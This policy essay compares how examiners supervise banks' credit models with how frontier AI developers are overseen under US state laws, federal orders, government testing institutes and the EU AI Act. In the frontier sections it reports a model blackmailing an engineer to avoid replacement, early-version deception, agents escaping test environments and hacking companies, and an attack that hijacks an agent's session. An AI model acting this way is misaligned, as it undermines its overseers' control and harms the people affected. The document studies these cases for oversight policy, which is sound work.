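| Control | What prevents unsafe or unauthorised actions | Human review and monitoring; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
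| Oversight | Who watches the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human review and monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep operating | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls work | Testing; documentation and auditability; suppliers; internal audit and independent challenge |

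Under the framework, a bank may classify the risk of each use by its possible consequences, how much authority the bank gives the system, and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

Suppose the invented bank adds a language model that reads applicants' bank statements and estimates their incomes for the scorecard. If a loan officer approves each estimate before the bank uses it, the bank has a "human in the loop". If the estimates go straight into the scorecard while an officer monitors them and can step in, the human is only "on the loop". The model is the same in both cases, but the second arrangement gives it more autonomy and so may call for stronger controls. An examiner could also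 consider how well the bank can explain its decisions and whether it can reverse wrong ones, which are two of the factors in Morrison Foerster's summary.

This approach suits general-purpose models, because a bank might use the same model to draft emails and to refuse loans. But the framework isn't binding, and banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Most of it describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. It therefore helps examiners ask better questions, but they gain no new grounds to object to a bank's answers.

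### A higher bar for criticism

A rule that the OCC and FDIC adopted in August 2026 limits when their examiners can criticise a bank. It took effect two days before the OCC issued the framework. According to Jones Day, it gives "unsafe or unsound practice" its first formal definition. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already caused material financial harm or be likely, if it continues, to materially harm the bank's finances or pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The rule also sets uniform standards for MRAs.

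The rule was part of a broader change. In February 2026, the OCC began reviewing whether its outstanding MRAs concerned material financial risks, following a similar effort at the Federal Reserve, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). In April it adopted a rule, listed in its *2026 Bulletins* (2026), against regulators' use of "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity will hurt a bank. The OCC also rewrote its enforcement manual so that corrective measures go no further than a specific deficiency requires, according to The Paypers' *OCC revises bank enforcement and supervision policies*.

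When it announced the rule, the OCC (2026) explained that the agencies want examiners to prioritize material financial risks over policies, process and documentation. The American Action Forum argues that examiners had extended their discretion to areas with little or no bearing on a bank's health. The argument has some merit, because a bank with 60 findings about paperwork may overlook the one about a problem that could make it fail. The bank also has little chance to contest any of the findings in public.

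But a credit model can harm many borrowers without threatening the bank. Suppose the scorecard refuses 500 good borrowers a year, and each loan would have earned $400. The bank loses $200,000 a year, which is trivial if it has $600 million in capital. An examiner would struggle to call that loss material.

She can still issue an MRA if the bank broke a law, such as by discriminating in its overrides. *Matters Requiring Attention for Violations of Laws and Regulations* (2026), an OCC proposal, would narrow this power too, by separating "substantive" violations from "technical" ones. How seriously examiners treat a refusal letter that gives the wrong reasons could depend on where the OCC draws that line.

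The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has called for scrapping the new limits, Law360 reported, and wants oversight to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks. Before a problem hurts anyone, the only evidence of it is often a weakness in process. For example, JPMorgan's reviewers learned that staff were copying data between spreadsheets by hand before the London Whale's largest losses.

Evidence of likely financial harm is even harder to find for a technology with a short record. If the invented bank had no way to shut off its income-reading model, the weakness would be obvious. But unless the examiner could connect it to a legal violation or a material financial risk, she might be limited to an observation, which the bank could ignore.

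## What have these checks caught, and what have they missed?

Examiners' findings are mostly secret, but between 2021 and 2025 three public authorities and one private monitor published accounts of their checks on credit algorithms. Regulators have also reviewed two of their own failures, at Silicon Valley Bank and Wells Fargo. Those failures show how supervision can go wrong even when examiners have wide access to a bank, though they had little to do with credit models.

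### Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple then reported a large gap between his terms and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, set the limits. The entrepreneur said a customer service agent couldn't explain the algorithm behind them.

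Goldman Sachs's card business belonged to a bank chartered in New York, so the New York State Department of Financial Services investigated. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Using a regression, they found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact.

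It also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained of discrimination. The bank could do so every time, and none of the factors it named was unlawful. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

This is a good answer to the accusation on Twitter that the bank treated similar men and women differently. It is weaker evidence about disparate impact, because it compares only people with equivalent credit records. If wives more often have short credit histories because the family's loans are in their husbands' names, the model could disadvantage women and still pass this comparison. The department didn't publish approval rates or a list of the factors it controlled for, and it didn't report a search for a less discriminatory model.

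The department did criticise the bank's customer service. New cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal their limits, and those who got a low limit had little idea why. Within days of the tweets, the bank dropped the waiting period and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. In June 2020, Apple and Goldman Sachs began inviting some refused applicants to join a programme that gives them steps to take, such as paying down card debt. Applicants who complete the steps are approved for the card. This is more useful advice than a refusal letter has to give. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved.

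### A private monitor at Upstart

Upstart's online platform assesses borrowers for banks and other lenders, using a machine-learning model that considers applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants who had attended other colleges. Upstart disputed this but stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. That December, it agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, test its model.

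Upstart (2020) told the CFPB that it had already been giving the bureau information about the model every quarter since 2017, under a letter in which CFPB staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against the company.

The monitor's access came from a contract, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020). Upstart had to provide the data the monitor needed and pay the monitor's fees, up to $1.75 million, regardless of the findings. The monitor had the final say over its reports, but it couldn't publish the model's score on any particular test. In return, the two advocacy groups promised not to sue Upstart over its platform under the credit and housing discrimination laws while the agreement lasted.

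Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), which contains the first published results, found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90 percent of the rate for white applicants. The monitor used 90 percent as its threshold for concern, rather than employment's four-fifths benchmark, because a developer can change an automated model and measure the effect much more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test. Differences in interest rates did not cross the monitor's threshold.

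The monitor found no sign that any single input was a proxy for race. Because it tested inputs one at a time, it couldn't rule out that the model combined several inputs into a proxy.

It then searched for less discriminatory models. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two of them with the existing model. The error score in the table covers predictions of both default and early repayment, and a higher score is worse.

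| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better still, at 0.90 or above |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart use the same method on future versions.

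### How much accuracy is too much to give up?

Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's standard for deciding whether an alternative model is accurate enough. The two sides agreed on how to measure error but not on what to compare it with.

Upstart tests two models on the same held-back groups of borrowers and looks at the difference between them in each group. The monitor asked how much the existing model's average error would vary by chance if Upstart measured it again, and accepted any alternative within that range. These invented figures show how the two methods can disagree:

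| Group of borrowers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 480 | 495 | 500 | 505 | 520 | 500 |
| Alternative's error | 485 | 500 | 505 | 510 | 525 | 505 |

The alternative is 5 points worse in every group, so it fails Upstart's test. But the existing model's error varies between groups with a standard deviation of 14.6, which gives its average a standard error of:

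14.6 ÷ √5 ≈ 6.5

The monitor would therefore accept any model with an average error up to 506.5, and the alternative passes.

Upstart's method is better for determining which model is more accurate, because it tests both models on the same borrowers. The monitor objected that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on borrowers from the same years as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on borrowers from a later period. The experiment was imperfect because the monitor had used some of the later data to design the alternative. Model 2 was also about as good as Upstart's model at predicting default alone.

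A weakness of the monitor's standard is that the permitted loss of accuracy depends partly on how much testing a lender does, because the standard error shrinks as the number of groups grows. The monitor calculated a limit of 10 points using five groups and about 5 points using fifteen, though nothing about Upstart's business had changed. Model 2 passed both, the second narrowly.

A limit based on money would be easier to defend, but Model 2's financial effects were mixed. Upstart would have earned more in fees, while its lenders and investors expected less profit. The profit estimate also assumed that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, which the monitor doubted because the model appeared to predict too many defaults.

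The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. Upstart now looks for alternative models whenever a group's approval ratio is below 0.90 and the gap is statistically significant. But developers tune a model to maximize one measure of accuracy, so most alternatives will score slightly lower on it. The monitor warned that a lender may rarely adopt an alternative if it accepts only those that exactly match its current model's accuracy, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its stricter standard can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor didn't verify this.

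The contract gave nobody the power to settle the dispute. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the advocacy groups could end the agreement and regain their right to sue for discrimination, but they had promised not to go to court to enforce the agreement itself.

### Examiners who built their own models

CFPB examiners had more power over the lenders they visited. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of credit card and car lenders by teams that included data scientists, lawyers and economists.

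At the card lenders, Black and Hispanic applicants had worse results than white applicants, and some of the scoring models contributed to the gaps. The teams asked the lenders to look for alternative models and also built some themselves with open-source software, keeping each lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to narrow the gaps meaningfully and predict about as well.

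Together with the Upstart results, this is strong evidence that less discriminatory models exist for real lenders. However, the bureau didn't publish what it counted as "comparable", which is what Upstart and its monitor disagreed about.

Some of the car lenders' models used more than 1,000 inputs. The lenders kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without checking by how much, even when it might also predict a protected characteristic such as race. They also hadn't checked whether their method for choosing the reasons in refusal letters gave accurate results, and a refused borrower could not have discovered this from her letter.

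Examiners directed the card lenders to search for alternative models and document why they chose one over another. They told the car lenders to review their inputs and test their methods for choosing reasons. When the bureau published its account, the card lenders had begun to comply and examiners were still reviewing the car lenders' work.

The bureau published these findings in January 2025. Regulation B no longer covers disparate impact, so the bureau's examiners would now struggle to give the card lenders the same instructions. They could still require the car lenders to give accurate reasons.

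### Earnest Operations

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the state Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office made its allegations in the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied them and admitted no violation, and no court has tested them.

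One of Earnest's models gave applicants points based on the average default rate at their college. The office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were not citizens and had no green card, before considering whether they could repay. The office also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

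Investigators also read internal messages, in which staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried about colleagues misapplying adjustments. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model without a written policy on exceptions. Earnest later designed another model partly or wholly to reproduce those earlier decisions. A statistical test of the new model might have found a gap, but investigators would have needed the company's records to trace its source.

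The refusal letters could give the wrong reason. Employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out educational factors the models used, and if the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used software to generate reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it reached that result.

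Earnest agreed to test its models every year, keep an inventory of them, and record the inputs, predictions and result for every application. It must also have methods to ensure it uses interpretable models, which federal law doesn't require. The attorney general's office can ask for raw data on Massachusetts customers to check compliance, and can go to court if Earnest breaks the agreement.

The settlement came late for many applicants. Earnest had stopped using college default rates in that model in September 2017 and dropped the immigration rule in June 2023. The agreement lets the attorney general use the money to compensate borrowers but doesn't require it.

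### What the investigators had in common

In all four cases, the investigators could see material that no applicant or outside researcher could.

| Case | Material that mattered most | Source of access | Power to change the lender's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card | Data on nearly 400,000 applicants | State regulator's authority | Regulator could enforce fair-lending law |
| Upstart | Applicant data and details of the model | Contract | None beyond ending the contract and suing for discrimination |
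| Card and car lenders | Lenders' data, models and policies | Federal examination | CFPB could issue directions and enforce the law |
| Earnest | Underwriting rules and internal messages | State investigation | Attorney general could sue |

Access by contract worked at Upstart, but it was slow. Relman Colfax, the monitor, reported that the safeguards for confidential information made its testing far more laborious than it would have been for a regulator or the company itself. Upstart agreed to the arrangement only after advocacy groups and senators pressured it, and the monitor suspected that many other companies would have refused.

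Access alone didn't change much. The monitor found a model it considered fairer and good enough, but Upstart was free to disagree. CFPB examiners made a similar finding and could direct lenders to act on it.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Wells Fargo

Supervisors can also fail to use the access and power they have. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on March 10, 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In its own review that April, the Federal Reserve reported that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

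The review concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they found problems, they didn't make sure the bank fixed them quickly enough. Staff had begun work on a formal agreement about the bank's risk management in 2022 but hadn't completed it when the bank failed.

One of the bank's failures resembled the London Whale case. When an internal model showed the bank exceeding its limits on interest-rate risk, managers changed the model. In April 2022 they assumed that customers would keep their deposits for longer, which lowered the measured risk even though the bank held the same bonds. Examiners did not issue a formal finding on the bank's interest-rate modelling until that November.

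Both sides of the argument about examiners' powers can cite this case. Many of the 31 findings concerned governance, auditing and other processes rather than the risk that destroyed the bank. But the way managers changed the model was also a matter of process, and most of the losses came after April 2022. A higher threshold for criticism wouldn't have shortened the delays, which were a separate problem.

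Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened perhaps as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The OCC had examiners working at the bank throughout. In a review of its own conduct published in April 2017, the OCC found that its examiners had known in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming their sales incentives. The lead examiner raised the complaints with a senior executive, but the OCC found no record that examiners had investigated the cause or made the bank do so.

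The Los Angeles Times reported on the sales pressure in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015. The OCC, the CFPB and the city imposed penalties totaling $185 million in September 2016, more than six years after the lead examiner asked about the complaints. In its own review, the OCC called its supervision of the bank's sales practices untimely and ineffective.

Examiners had access to the evidence at both banks. They didn't follow it up at Wells Fargo, and at Silicon Valley Bank they documented much of it but acted too slowly. A resident examiner may hesitate to accuse managers she works with every day, especially while the bank is profitable. Outsiders such as journalists and city lawyers have less access but also less reason to accept a reassuring answer.

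### How much can a few cases prove?

Published cases are a biased sample. Regulators investigated Apple Card because famous people complained, and they reviewed Silicon Valley Bank and Wells Fargo because those failures were too large to ignore. Examiners' less prominent successes normally stay confidential. To protect lenders' identities, the CFPB refers to "institutions" even when a finding may concern only one. It also didn't publish how many models its examiners reviewed.

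The cases therefore show that some lenders use a model when a fairer one of equal accuracy is available, and that some don't always give the true reasons for a refusal. They can't show what share of lenders have these faults, or whether examiners catch most of the faults.

Economists have partly got around the secrecy by studying large numbers of banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, uses records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more attention than banks of similar size and complexity that rank lower in other districts. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

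John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied the opposite situation in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2021). In 1983, a regulator of savings and loan associations moved one of its offices from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the staff stayed behind. Examinations in that district fell sharply, and its lenders took more risk than similar lenders elsewhere. The move had nothing to do with how risky those lenders were, so the study is good evidence that examination itself restrains risk.

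A bank's rating also depends on who examines it. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examinations on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare the two sets of examiners at the same banks. They found that federal examiners downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did.

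All three studies concern the soundness of banks, which researchers can measure by counting failures and bad loans. There is much less evidence on whether fair-lending examinations change who gets credit. Researchers still find discrimination in mortgage and car lending decades after Congress banned it, but they can't tell from this how much there would have been without examiners. To find out whether examiners improve credit models, a researcher would need to compare approval rates and defaults at examined and unexamined lenders, before and after each examination. Outside the mortgage market, no public database records both an applicant's race and whether the lender approved them.

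## How are frontier models overseen now?

The officials who found faults in credit models could read a lender's records, and some could order the lender to make changes. The US laws written for frontier models give officials much less power. Three states require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and federal officials test models only if the developer agrees. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting officials demand documents and test models themselves.

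### California's disclosure law

California passed the first of the state laws, *SB 53*, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition would not cover a model that wrongly refused loans to 100,000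 people.

The framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, but the developer sets these thresholds itself. The framework must also cover how the developer uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from theft. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results.

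Developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. However, the law gives no official the right to inspect a model, and legislators left out the independent audits and "kill switch" that earlier proposals contained, according to the law firm Steptoe.

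### New York's AI office inside its bank supervisor

New York's law is the most direct transfer from bank supervision so far. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, places the state's AI office within the Department of Financial Services, where it reports to the superintendent. The department previously investigated Apple Card, and it now has authority over AI developers that have nothing to do with finance, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) pointed out.

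The original bill for New York's RAISE Act would have let the attorney general see developers' unredacted safety plans. Legislators made the new office responsible for receiving reports while bringing the act closer to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The two states' laws now require identical frameworks and release reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

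The office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Large developers must register with it before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew every two years. They must name their main owners and contacts who will answer the office's questions. Registration resembles a licence, but the act doesn't require the office to judge whether a developer is safe before accepting its registration.

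DIGIT also receives two kinds of confidential report. Large developers normally send a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2028, DIGIT will publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

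The definition of an incident is narrow. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer must report the theft under that heading only if it results in death or bodily injury. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, September 2026) described several cases of AI agents breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies. If nobody was hurt, a similar break-out might be reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls and this materially increased catastrophic risk. The office could therefore learn about some near misses from the news rather than from developers.

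DIGIT can write rules and may add reporting or publication requirements, but the act gives it no express power to enter a developer's offices, read its internal records or test its models. The department had Goldman Sachs's own records in the Apple Card case, but DIGIT's staff will mostly read summaries that developers write for them.

The attorney general can seek the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking the developer's own framework, so a developer that commits to less in its framework has fewer ways to violate it. DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to register. A full year of fines would total $365,000 plus any unpaid fees, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large"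 developer.

The funding arrangement comes from financial regulation. Harris, then the department's superintendent, told legislators in budget testimony that the roughly 3,000 institutions it regulated paid its operating expenses. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large frontier developers will likewise pay pro rata shares of all DIGIT's direct and indirect costs. This protects the office from some budget cuts and lets it pay for specialists without taxpayer money. But few companies have more than $500 million in revenue and train models this large, so each will pay a noticeable share and have a reason to complain if the office grows.

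The office is still very small. In September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

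### Illinois adds an audit

New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text does not include this requirement.

Illinois then became the first state to adopt an audit requirement when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Large developers will have to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits and the duty to have a framework begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and the penalties match New York's, according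 to Latham & Watkins (2026).

A compliance audit checks only whether a developer followed its own framework. If the framework promises to test each new model for its ability to help make weapons, the auditor can check that the developer ran the tests and acted on the results, but may have no basis for objecting that the tests were too easy. The developer also picks the auditor and, like Upstart, pays for the work.

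Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Developers are unlikely to build a separate model for the other 47 states, so in practice these laws set a national standard.

### Federal pressure on the states

The Trump administration wants a single, light national AI policy. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so blocking one takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. Congress has been reluctant to act, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

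The administration has nevertheless become more involved in testing. In June 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the order provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a period for the government to review a model before its release. Participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order does not require licensing or advance approval.

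Companies can still feel pressure to accept a voluntary review if the government is also a large customer. In late July, officials were reportedly close to finishing the White House framework for reviewing frontier models, but observers still didn't know which models it would cover or whether companies could really decline (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

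On September 29, the president signed Executive Order 14434, the source of the OCC's term "super intelligence". The order is mainly about vocabulary, but it also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a federal legal definition (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). A definition could matter a good deal if Congress later uses it to decide which companies a law covers. The same day, the White House unveiled an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

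A bill in Congress from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. State attorneys general have also pressed Congress to act on AI's risks to the financial system (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The same year, the bank regulators left AI agents out of their own guidance.

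### Government testers in the US and UK

Two government institutes test frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's technology ministry. Their technical staff try to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Neither institute has the legal power to demand access to a model, fine a developer or block a release.

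Their work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf, shows what cooperation can achieve. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US institute had found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents could take control of the agent's session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

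The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The company gave it versions of models without some of their usual refusals, details of its internal policies, and access to the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. This is more access than most outside researchers get, and it let the testers look for weaknesses in each layer of protection separately.

But these institutes test products, while a bank examiner also looks at the company. A tester may find that a safeguard fails without learning whether staff had warned about it or who decided to release the model anyway. A developer that dislikes the results can also offer less access next time.

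### One European law, two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act regulates both credit models and general-purpose models, but in different ways. It regulates credit models by their use, classifying AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except for systems that detect fraud.

The provider of a credit-scoring system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design it so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider assesses whether it meets these requirements, usually without an outside auditor, and registers it in an EU database. Before using the system, the lender must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The lender must also follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that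 the system is being used. Applicants can ask for an explanation, in addition to their rights under the GDPR.

A bank that starts using a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants changes the system's purpose, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has the provider's duties as well as the lender's, and can't satisfy them by pointing to the chatbot's developer. The bank's national financial supervisor will normally check its credit system, so this part of the act builds directly on bank supervision.

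The AI Act regulates general-purpose models themselves, whatever their users do with them. All providers must document how they built the model, help the companies that build on it understand its capabilities and limits, follow copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models have some exemptions.

Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it; reduce serious risks; protect the model from theft; and report serious incidents.

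The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a model's provider. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. The Commission can then order the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

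A code of practice published in July 2025 gives providers one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, independent evaluators should test a model with systemic risk before release. A provider can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Providers also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning of them. Unlike the US definition, this reporting duty applies even if no one is injured.

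The two parts of the act have different timetables:

| Duties | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models released earlier | August 2, 2027 |
| Credit scoring and other listed high-risk uses | December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2, 2026 |

EU negotiators agreed on the postponement in May 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The Commission can already enforce the duties on frontier developers, while lenders have another year to prepare, even though regulators have checked credit models for decades.

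The main differences between these systems are in access and penalties:

| | Who is covered | What they must disclose | Who may look inside | Independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Public framework and release reports; incidents to the state | No inspection right in the law | No | $1 million per violation |
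| New York | As in California | As in California, plus registration | No inspection right in the law | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Mainly large developers | Similar to California | Auditor chosen by the developer, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, systemic-risk models | Providers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | Training-data summary to the public; documents and incidents to officials | AI Office and experts it appoints | No yearly audit; outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
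| US and UK institutes | Developers that agree | Whatever they agree to share | Government testers, by consent | No | None |

### What a developer publishes about itself

The public gets most of its information about frontier models from system cards, long documents in which developers report how they tested a new model. California and New York both let developers include the report required for a release in the system card.

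Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, included many of the elements these laws now require. In one experiment, people with no special expertise tried to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the company's safety framework, so it released the model with stronger protections against theft and misuse.

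The card also contained unflattering results. In an invented scenario, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84 percent of trials. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found so much deception in an early version that it advised Anthropic against releasing that version, and Anthropic released a later one.

The card is useful evidence, because a company that wanted only to advertise would have left all this out. But Anthropic designed most of the tests, set the threshold and decided what the results meant, and readers can't check whether it left out other tests. At a bank, someone who didn't build the model would at least have looked at the same evidence before the model's release.

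New York's law addresses part of this problem. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But to prove a violation, someone would have to obtain the full records.

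### How much should an outside auditor see?

Proposals for independent audits differ mostly in the access they would give auditors. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, distinguishes several kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also study and change the model's internal workings. The paper also describes access to material outside the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

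Suppose a model refuses every request for help with a nerve agent. A black-box auditor could report that the model refused the requests she tried. A white-box auditor could retrain a copy to stop refusing, then test whether it had the dangerous knowledge. If it did, stolen weights would be dangerous even if the public version always refused. With access to the company's records, she could also learn whether its staff had already run this test and what they did about the result.

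*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The levels measure how much confidence an audit can support, so a model audited at the highest level could still be dangerous. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

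Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company, including its security, how it uses unreleased models, and how its managers make safety decisions. Such an audit would be more like a bank examination and would catch problems that tests of a finished product can't, such as managers ignoring a warning from their own staff.

Grading would help readers tell a week of black-box testing from a year of access to staff and records, since a developer can now describe both as "third-party evaluation". Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They could gain business if governments required audits, but they also know from experience what developers withhold.

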